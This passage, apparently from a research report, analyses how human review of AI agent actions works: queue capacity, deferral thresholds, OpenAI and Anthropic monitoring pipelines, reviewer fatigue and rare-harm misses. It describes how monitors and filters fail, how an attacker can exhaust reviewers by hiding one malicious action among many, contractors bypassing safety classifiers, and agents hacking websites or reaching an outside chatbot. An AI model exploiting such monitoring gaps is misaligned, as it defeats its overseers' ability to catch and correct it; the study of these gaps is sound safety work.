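How long a case waits depends on how close reviewers are to capacity. In the simplest model, cases arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one reviewer (or a team that works as one) handles them in turn at an average rate μ, spending a random time on each. The average time from arrival to decision is 1/(μ − λ). With capacity for 100 cases an hour, the average times are as follows.

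| Arrivals per hour | Average time in the system | Average number of cases in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 minutes | 1 |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 9 |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 1 hour | 99 |
| Over 100 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

A review takes 36 seconds on average in every row, and the rest of the time is spent waiting. Cases arrive in bursts, and reviewers can't use the time they spend idle in a quiet period to handle cases that arrive later. At 99 arrivals an hour, they have only 1% of their time free to clear the backlog from a burst, so some of it often remains when the next burst arrives.

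Small changes to a checker can therefore cause long delays. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions an hour and the checker defers 9% of them. If a new threshold makes it defer 9.9%, deferred cases rise from 90 to 99 an hour, and the average time to a decision rises from six minutes to an hour. If an action can be undone for only ten minutes, most reviews would then come too late to reverse it. *SARC* concludes that a company can't set its escalation rule separately from its staffing.

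*Queue & AI* (2026) states that if λ tasks arrive per hour and each needs an average of m hours of a person's attention, the queue stays stable only when λm is less than the hours available. In the example of 100,000 actions, suppose a careful review takes one minute. Deferring 60% of the actions creates 1,000 hours of work a day, but a team that can review 6,000 has only 100 hours. Rearranging the queue can't make up a tenfold shortage, so the company has to hire people, defer fewer cases or accept that most deferred cases will get the default outcome. *Queue & AI* also counts the work created when an AI system's output fails.

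Facebook's researchers found a similarly abrupt rise when they simulated the company's moderation queues. In *QUEST*, Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) tested a plan to give reviewers in Texas another queue of posts. The plan would have raised the reviewers' workload by about 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 of the 1,660 hours available. Their utilisation, the share of available time spent on reviews, would have risen from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision from 189 to 1,343 seconds. That is a sevenfold rise, compared with the roughly ninefold rise the simple model would predict. The paper obscures commercially sensitive numbers, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact times.

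Makhijani and colleagues used a simulation because real queues violate the formulas' assumptions. The numbers of posts and reviewers change through the day, posts move between queues or return for another look, and each reviewer can handle only certain languages and subjects. There can also be enough reviewers on average even when no post is reviewed in time. In one of Lykouris and Weng's examples, all the posts arrive early in the period and all the reviewers arrive later, after the posts have stopped attracting readers. A company whose agents run overnight while its reviewers sleep has a milder version of this problem.

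Lykouris and Weng propose making deferral depend on the length of the queue. Their algorithm estimates the loss from letting the AI system's decision on a post stand for as long as people are likely to see the post. It sends the post to a reviewer only if that loss exceeds a penalty that grows with the number of similar posts already waiting. A borderline post might go to a reviewer on a quiet morning but stay with the AI system during an election. They prove that the average excess loss can grow in proportion to the longest post lifetime if the AI system decides everything or if everything is sent to people. With their algorithm, it grows no faster than the square root of that lifetime. The proof assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, so it accounts for losses from delayed reviews but not from rushed ones.

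Operators of AI agents can limit how many cases reach reviewers because, unlike social media platforms, they control the source of the cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. According to *SARC*, telling agents the rules in advance also helps, because agents that plan around them make fewer requests that need human review.

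### When deferring more makes the system less safe

So far the reviewer's catch rate has stayed fixed within each arrangement. If it falls as cases pile up, each extra deferral can eventually let more harm through than it stops. Turan simulated this with the 125 hand-labelled agent actions described earlier. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C reviews. After that, its reliability drops by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

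With C set at 25, the system let through the fewest dangerous actions, 42%, when the guard escalated 64% of all actions. When the guard escalated everything, 57% of dangerous actions got through. With a reviewer who had twice the stamina, the best escalation rate rose to 72%, and 22% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when the guard escalated everything. An intermediate rate worked best because the guard was weak on its own and escalating too many actions exhausted the reviewer.

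An attacker can exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan compared a guard that escalates 88% of harmless actions with one that escalates 26%. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against the first guard. The second guard stopped every attack until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 it did no better than the first.

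These results follow from the assumed fatigue, not from observations of people. Any model in which reliability only falls with load, and falls far enough, will produce a best deferral rate below 100%. Assuming that the reviewer starts out perfect is also optimistic, so the true share of dangerous actions that get through could be higher. The 64% and 72% figures are specific to a small set of deliberately hard actions and would be poor guides to setting a real guard. The simulation does show that passing more cases to a person can make the system less safe.

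### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of how much human review AI agents need. The team works mainly at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. Their framework, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), goes beyond an agent's accuracy to measure how much human review a company would need for the agent and its reviewers together to reach a chosen level of reliability.

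Let k be the share of cases in which the company accepts the agent's answer, s the success rate on those, and h the success rate on cases that go to a reviewer. The reliability of the combined system is

R = ks + (1 − k)h

READY looks for the oversight policy that has the lowest expected cost while keeping R at or above a target Y. In this study, each policy sets a single threshold on the agent's confidence. The company accepts answers at or above the threshold and sends the rest to a person. Every case costs the same to run, and every review adds the same extra cost, so the cheapest policy that meets the target is the one with the fewest reviews.

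The researchers tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases. In one type of case, the agent must determine from medical records whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It finds the relevant measurements, applies the clinical standard and answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and gives its confidence as a percentage. The researchers used half of the cases to choose each system's threshold, then tested that fixed threshold on the other half. A system qualified at a target of 76% only if the lower end of its estimate's statistical margin was at least 76%.

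OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases used to choose thresholds, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. Both qualified at the 76% target, but GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Given a randomly chosen right answer and wrong answer, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. As a result, the answers accepted without review were right about 84% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4, even though people reviewed fewer of Sonnet 5's answers. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

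Other results in the study make the ten-point gap look less precise. Many systems state only a few different confidence levels, so their thresholds move in jumps. Qwen-3.7-Plus matched MiniMax-M3 in accuracy and ranked its answers better, yet it needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because the nearest threshold it could use gave far more reliability than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used just five confidence levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. When the researchers also required the agent to reach its answer without serious errors, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 narrowed to 5.3 points (46.9% against 41.6%).

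A low deferral rate didn't guarantee that a system would qualify either. GLM-5.2 sent 10.9% of its cases to review, the lowest share of any system. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but it failed to qualify because the lower end of the margin of error was 72.5%. Better reviewers couldn't have changed that result, because they saw too few of the cases.

No one reviewed the deferred cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that people would resolve 90% of them correctly. This caps the system's reliability at 90%, because no agent did better than that on the answers it kept. When the researchers lowered the assumption to 80%, the average share of cases sent to review, over all 16 systems and a range of targets, rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. At the 76% target, Sonnet 5's share rose from 29.6% to 41.6% and GPT-5.4's from 39.2% to 68.8%. The shares rose because the agents had to leave more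 of their weaker answers to people to make up for the reviewers' lower accuracy. If the extra load then made reviewers even less accurate, the calculated share would rise again.

READY also reports the lowest reviewer success rate at which each chosen threshold would still qualify, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A company could compare its own reviewers' success rate with these figures. Chatrath and colleagues point out that it would need to measure that rate on the cases the agent defers, because these may be harder than average and may become harder still as the agent defers fewer of them.

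The method would need changes before it could be used to evaluate a safety checker. It assumes that someone reviews every deferred case, so r is 1 and the calculation leaves out queues and default outcomes. It also relies on agents finishing their work before anyone reviews it, which let the researchers try many thresholds on the same recorded runs. If a person blocks a coding agent's command halfway through a task, the agent does something else, and the company has to rerun the task to see what the agent does instead.

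The measure of success matters even more. This study counts every wrong answer the same, so when harm is rare, a checker that allowed everything would meet almost any target. READY permits an additional limit on severe losses, which the clinical study didn't use. For a safety checker, that limit would have to be the main target, and M is the obvious quantity to restrict.

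## Who receives the deferred cases, and do they reach anyone?

A whole system's miss rate depends heavily on r, the share of deferred cases that someone reviews, and c, the share of harmful ones that the reviewer catches. Both depend on who the reviewer is. A coding agent's question about deleting branches usually goes to the user who set the task, while a warning that an agent has tampered with its monitoring goes to the company's safety or security staff. A company can also pay contractors to read doubtful cases or give them to a second AI system, but some cases go to nobody.

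| Recipient | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Knows the purpose of the task, may not understand the command | Seconds, in the middle of other work | Own files and accounts | To get the task finished |
| Safety or security staff | Know the threats, often lack the background to the task | Enough for a small number of cases | Can investigate, and may be able to stop the agent | To prevent incidents without holding up colleagues |
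| Contractors | Know the written instructions | Often limited by targets | Usually just a label or recommendation | To work fast and agree with the instructions |
| A second AI system | Whatever records the operator supplies | Plenty | Whatever the operator delegates | Depends on its training |
| Nobody | None | None | None, so the default outcome applies | None |

The user is the best judge of what they wanted. In the branch deletion, even an outsider with years of security training couldn't tell whether the request covered the copies on the shared server. But if someone asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, the user is under suspicion, so asking them to approve the answer would be pointless.

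Users also have a reason to say yes quickly, because each unanswered question adds to the time a session spends waiting. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

Security staff have the opposite problem. They may be able to recognise data theft but not know that an engineer asked the agent to copy the database. They have to contact the engineer to find out, so settling a case may take an hour even if they can read it in a minute.

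Contractors add reading time cheaply, but it is hard to give them sensitive cases. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 Anthropic confirmed an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and had used the models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out. A contractor who reviewed biological-risk flags would need to see some of the most dangerous conversations the company has.

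A reviewer also needs the power to act on a decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that naming someone who lacks the necessary powers "assigns accountability without control". An analyst who can read an agent's record but has to ask another team to stop the agent lacks that control until the other team answers. If the agent keeps working in the meantime, a rejection may arrive after the agent has built later steps on the disputed one.

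### OpenAI: about 1,000 conversations in five months

OpenAI's *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment*, published in March 2026, describes how the company checks its own coding agents. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals or takes actions its developers did not intend. Shortly after an agent finishes a task, a monitor reads the whole trajectory, which is the record of everything the agent saw and did.

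By then the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI sent to its Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team. Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behaviour to test the defences. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

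Pistillo and colleagues calculate from these figures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of trajectories went to people. Over five months, 1,000 alerts is about 45 a week, which two teams can investigate properly, especially if some are the company's own tests.

Staff have about 30 minutes to dismiss an alert or pause the agent's activity, but a quick review doesn't always stop the agent quickly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent found an indirect route to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A count of cases reviewed would not show this delay between review and action.

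### Anthropic: about 50 trajectories a week

Anthropic's pipeline, which monitors internal usage, handles more traffic and has more stages. An appendix to the company's *Risk Report* of August 2026 describes it, and the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes the appendix at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The main monitors are two Claude models. One reads only what the agent produced, and the other also reads the agent's instructions. Both check for serious violations of the user's intent, deliberate sabotage of a task, and attempts to weaken the company's security or hide from monitoring.

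The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, or roughly 100,000 a week, according to Anthropic figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected. Even at this very low deferral rate, reading every flagged transcript would take more than 800 people working full time, assuming 20 minutes per transcript.

A second stage therefore removes common kinds of false alarm and passes the rest to a hierarchical summarisation tool. The tool uses a model to summarise individual pieces of activity, and then groups of those summaries, so a person can start with an overview and open only the records that look worst. Anthropic has used the same technique to look for harmful uses of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. In that work, the summaries flag users for people to investigate.

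The tool sends the most concerning actions by the company's internal agents to AI control researchers, who study how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. They read about 50 trajectories a week and escalate them further as needed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Records monitored | Tens of millions in five months | Roughly 50 to 100 million a week |
| Records sent to people | About 45 a week | About 50 a week |
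| Share of records sent to people | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.00005% to 0.0001% |
| First human readers | Safety Oversight and security incident staff | AI control researchers |
| Time to human review or response | 30 minutes to dismiss an alert or pause the activity | Review almost always within a week |

Anthropic does not publish its total traffic, so Pistillo and colleagues worked it out from the number of flags and the flagging rate. The two companies may also count a "trajectory" or a "transcript" differently, and their figures are from different months.

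The difference in timing matters more than the small difference in weekly numbers. A review that comes several days later can reveal a pattern of bad behavior in a model, but it will usually come too late to stop an agent in the middle of a task. Anthropic says its reviews are faster early in a deployment, when staff know least about how the model behaves.

### What 50 cases a week can mean

The simplest explanation for such small numbers is that agents seldom do anything seriously wrong. OpenAI's results fit this, since many of the moderate alerts were tests and none of the real conversations reached the top level. But a low number of alerts is weak evidence if nobody knows what the monitor misses. thezvi points out that models under evaluation at Anthropic hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to do a large retrospective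 review. Evaluations differ from ordinary internal work, but the company had records of these incidents too.

The filters may also be very good at discarding harmless cases. Anthropic's second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, according to thezvi's summary of the August report. But it also discards some genuine cases, and in two of the instances Anthropic reported, it discarded most of them.

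A filter like that can still be worth having. Suppose 20 of a week's 100,000 flags concern something serious, and the filter keeps eight of them. If the factor of 185 holds for everyday traffic, the filter also leaves about 540 false alarms. Staff who read 50 of the remaining cases at random would find an average of 0.7 serious ones a week, and with a perfect ranking they would find all eight. Without the filter, 50 random flags a week would include a serious case about once every two years. The filter therefore makes random reading over 70 times as productive, although losing 12 of the 20 serious cases is a bad result.

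How much the losses matter depends on whether the filter discards cases at random or predictably. If each serious case independently has a 40% chance of surviving, and an agent seriously misbehaves ten times, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one case reaches the next stage. If the filter always discards a particular kind of misbehaviour, repeating it won't make it any more likely to reach the next stage. thezvi considers random losses probably tolerable and worries more about predictable ones, which a capable agent might learn to exploit.

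Less reassuringly, the number may reflect how much staff can read. Anthropic appears to monitor at least ten times as much traffic per week as OpenAI did, yet its researchers read about the same number of cases. If the filters passed on every case above a fixed level of seriousness, the number should rise with traffic. Differences in the agents, monitors and severity scales could also explain the similarity, so this is only weak evidence. But even with 185 times fewer false alarms, several hundred flags a week would remain, so something else must reduce them to 50.

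A team can reasonably set its filter to flag only as many cases as its staff can read. As the earlier example of 100,000 actions showed, reading the most suspicious cases carefully can be much safer than hurrying through all of them. But the number of cases read doesn't measure the number of problems. If the number of serious cases doubled, a team that always read the top 50 would still report reading 50.

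A company could check by reading a random sample of the flags that its filter discards, but the sample would have to be large. If staff read 300 discarded flags and found nothing serious, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% were serious. With 100,000 discarded flags a week, that could still mean up to about 1,000 serious ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends also sampling the cases that a monitor never flags. If reviewers oversample risky cases, they have to reweight the results to match the normal mix of cases before estimating how often the system misses something.

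Limited reading time would matter most during an incident. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000 flags. People reading 50 a week would need 100 weeks to finish, and the agents might trigger more in the meantime. Review might go faster in a real emergency, because staff would presumably drop other work and many flags might describe the same behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues accept that review could speed up but doubt it would speed up enough in a severe incident.

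### How many planted cases reach a person?

Companies test offline monitoring by writing synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the sort of harmful action a misaligned agent might take, and checking whether the monitor flags them. GovAI found that outsiders could not judge the whole pipeline from the results Anthropic and OpenAI had published. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged the synthetic attacks, but not how many passed the later filters and reached a human reviewer.

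A monitor's catch rate could be much higher than the share of harmful transcripts that people act on. Suppose a company plants 100 harmful transcripts and the monitor flags 90. If the filter keeps 40% of those, 36 remain. If the summarising tool brings half of them to a reviewer, 18 reach a person, and a reviewer who recognises 90% of them will act on about 16. The company could truthfully publish a 90% catch rate for its monitor even though people acted on only about 16% of the planted transcripts.

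OpenAI's main published result was that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. GovAI objects that this proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases. Employees who report a suspicious transcript have also already reviewed it themselves.

Anthropic's August report, published after GovAI's analysis, supplies some of the missing evidence by giving results for the second stage. The results support GovAI's concern. In two cases the filter discarded most of what the monitor had caught, and a reader could learn little about those cases from a high score for the monitor. The last steps, summarisation and human review, remain largely untested. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of them. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

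Apollo Research has tested the automated part of two products, Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review, by planting failures in real trajectories and measuring what the checker missed. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review the cases such systems defer. In the formula for the whole system's miss rate, c for both companies' internal reviewers and the share of harmful cases that reach them are therefore still guesses.

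### Eleven months of flags that reached nobody

Anthropic's biological-risk safeguards failed at an earlier point, because the setting mentioned above switched off both blocking and logging on the platforms where contractors rate its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people with access to these platforms generated around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations, and many of the outside vendors responsible for vetting them did little to screen out those who might want to cause harm.

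If the setting had disabled only the blocking, the classifiers would have worked like an offline monitor. Harmful answers could have reached the contractors, but staff would have received the flags and might have found the fault by noticing that a flagged conversation had continued. But the setting also disabled the logging, so the review queue looked the same as if no contractor had asked for anything dangerous.

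The fault still existed when Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* under its current safety policy, in February 2026. The company listed real-time classifiers among its protections and rated the risk that its models would help someone produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and in August it revised the February rating upward to "low".

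To find out what it had missed, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts and have Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people had sent during the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations dealt with knowledge that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

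That is fairly good evidence about the 62 transcripts, which people read in full. It is weaker evidence about the 378 red-teaming transcripts, because a sample of 30 could show no problems even if nearly a tenth of the 378 had one. Red-teaming would also have been good cover for someone with bad intentions. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, most easily as a red-teamer. For everything else, the result depends on Sonnet 5's ability to recognise a dangerous request.

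The review also happened up to a year after the conversations, too late to withhold a harmful answer. After the discovery, Anthropic thought it more likely that there were similar faults it didn't know about. Regularly sending a test message that should trigger a flag would expose such a fault the first time the flag failed to arrive, if someone was checking for it.

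## What happens to human judgement as deferred cases pile up?

The calculations above gave a hurried reviewer a catch rate of 15%. That is close to what Anthropic reported in August 2026, when paid testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands that Claude Code appeared to be asking them to approve. Four mechanisms could help to explain a figure that low:

- Tiredness: attention wears down over a shift, and rest restores it.
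- Habituation: after many similar prompts, people answer without reading, and rest may not cure that.
- The low-prevalence effect: people miss rare targets more often because they are rare, even when fresh.
- Automation bias: people lean on a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it.

Approval fatigue is usually a mixture of tiredness and habituation, which both grow with the number of cases. The low-prevalence effect depends on the share of cases that are harmful, so people can judge even a short queue badly if harmful cases are rare.

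### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was false, so nothing dangerous could run. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands.

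The testers stopped 143 commands and the classifier stopped 937, including 137 that both stopped. The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped six that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If an objection from either were enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. This would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

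A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers did worse on the commands that the classifier missed. They stopped only 5.2% of the commands it allowed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of 6. Perhaps the commands that looked harmless to the classifier also looked harmless to people. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so one or two hard ones could account for much of the pattern.

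Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so this compares people who met it early with people who met it late. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random. If it wasn't, the people who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least from the start.

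The decline explains only a small part of the misses. If the catch rate had stayed at 17%, the testers would still have approved five dangerous commands out of six. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer started out perfect and never fell below 20%, so these testers began below the simulation's lowest rate. The decline could still matter, because the catch rate fell past about 10%, the point below which no command was worth deferring at the invented prices used earlier.

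### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers worked in a practice environment, so they lost nothing by approving a harmful action, whereas a programmer who approves the deletion of a production database may spend the weekend restoring it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar problem in research on automation bias. Nine of the studies it collected found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine had recruited people with no stake in the outcome from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. By the same reasoning, 13.6% may be too low for engineers working on their own systems. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

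Anthropic reported no false alarm rate for this test, either for the testers or for the classifier, so nobody outside the company can tell how many harmless prompts the testers refused. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false alarm rate given earlier comes from Anthropic employees' real sessions, not from this test.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It had designed the classifier to block irreversible and destructive actions, which a test of "clearly dangerous" prompts is likely to include. These objections make the exact figures doubtful, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points.

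Anthropic also studied real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had something at stake, so the comparison answers part of the objection about the testers. But users chose their own mode, and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if auto mode sessions were flagged more often for trivial reasons, that alone would lower their share of serious cases.

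### Tired or merely used to it?

People who monitor for a rare signal get worse at detecting it over a long watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes it as well documented. However, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in the classic vigilance experiments appears briefly and vanishes, while a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also waits for an answer, so a lapse of a few seconds does no damage unless the user clicks during it.

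In one experiment on deferred cases, people's accuracy didn't change between the beginning and the end. For *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies each, chosen from those that a learning-to-defer system had passed on. The researchers had picked 150 because it was too few to tire people, so the result rules out only a rapid decline. The annotator whose record Mou and colleagues used did get sharply worse, but towards the end of a session.

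Anthropic's session figures can't separate tiredness from habituation, because both build up with the number of prompts. An experiment could separate them by giving testers a break after 50 prompts. Tired testers should recover after the break, but habituated ones might keep clicking through the prompts.

Reviewers can become less strict over months, and tiredness is a poor explanation for such a slow change. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents on GitHub. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of the reviews. The typical pull request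 did not get smaller. Reviewers also weren't becoming more lenient in general, since approval of pull requests written by people in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June.

The reviewers who approved more also commented less, and Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. But reviewers mostly comment on problems, so if the agents' code improved, they would approve more and comment less even if they read as carefully as before. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. The median time before a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they think reflects longer queues more than longer reading.

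Hospitals have a much longer record of the same problem. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and other dangers, but doctors can override the warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates can exceed 90%. It describes how repeated false alarms make overriding a habit, so that doctors also dismiss warnings that could have prevented harm. It also cites reductions of up to 81% in medication errors among hospital inpatients where such systems are in use, so warnings can evidently be useful even if doctors dismiss most of them.

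Many overrides are also correct. If a patient has already taken a drug without a reaction, the doctor should dismiss an allergy warning about it. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), Poly, Islam and colleagues therefore set out to review both how common overrides were and whether they were appropriate. The published approval rates for coding agents don't show whether the approvals were appropriate.

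### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Many Claude Code users may well approve permission prompts by reflex, but their approval rate can't establish it. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts and takes this as a sign that many do. Suppose a programmer had to review all 1,000 commands in the invented week, 20 of them harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 980, or 98%. A reviewer who refused 30 at random without reading any would approve 97%, a lower rate, but would stop only 0.6 of the 20 harmful commands on average.

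Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the plans Claude presents before starting work, which users reject 39% of the time. This is better evidence, because it shows that the same population will push back when the question is worth answering. But a user may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong database or does too much at once. Plans are also written in ordinary language and presented while the user is thinking about the task. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore reflects differences in what people are judging as well as in how carefully they judge it.

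Some approval prompts give a careful reader very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and identified an uninformative approval prompt as a contributing factor in 31 of them. Prompts typically show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so even a well-rested user who studied every word of the prompt could approve something disastrous.

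Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study warns tool makers against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, since they may only reflect habit or a deadline. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Someone who watches the agent's work and steps in when it goes wrong is supervising it, even if they approve every prompt. It is still unclear how closely such people read the prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) lists as a hypothesis for future work that developers read less closely as requests accumulate.

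### Rare harm is easier to miss

People searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, they missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. That paper lists later replications with letters, road hazards, baggage scans and medical images.

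Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to a hospital screening service's usual caseload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed almost as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read only those 100 cases, so half of the cases they saw showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news article on the study.

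The effect may be worse for very rare targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches from an airport-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These percentages refer to particular items, such as one type of weapon, not to illegal items as a whole. For AI agents, the equivalent would be an unusual kind of attack, which a reviewer might miss even while catching familiar ones.

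Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for such misses. People may become less able to tell a target from a harmless item (lower sensitivity), or they may need more evidence before calling something a target (a stricter criterion). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion became much stricter, with an average standardised difference of 1.80, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. That average is probably too high, because there were signs that small studies with large effects were more likely to be published. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

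A stricter criterion can be the right response to rarity if the aim is simply to make few mistakes. Let b be the base rate, and let L and B be the costs of a miss and a wrong block, as before. A reviewer minimises the expected cost by stopping a command when the evidence is at least

(1 − b)B / (bL)

times as likely to come from a harmful command as from a harmless one. Suppose that the evidence for harmful and harmless commands follows two bell curves of equal width, with averages 2.5 standard deviations apart. The same eyesight then gives very different results.

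| Harmful share | Cost of a miss | Harmful commands missed | Harmless commands stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a wrong block | 11% | 11% |
| 2% | Same as a wrong block | 62% | 0.25% |
| 2% | 100 times a wrong block | 6% | 17% |

When 2% of commands are harmful, a reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible would miss most of the harmful ones. To give misses their proper weight, a reviewer would have to block a sixth of the harmless commands. Few programmers would tolerate that, and nothing in their ordinary work encourages it, since each needless refusal wastes a few minutes and they may never encounter a dangerous command.

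### When rarity doesn't hurt

In the galaxy experiment, people did better on the rare kind of galaxy and worse on the common kind, which is nearly the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues showed different groups of people sets of galaxies in which 10%, 50% or 90% were smooth. People classified smooth galaxies correctly 79% of the time when 10% were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when 90% were.

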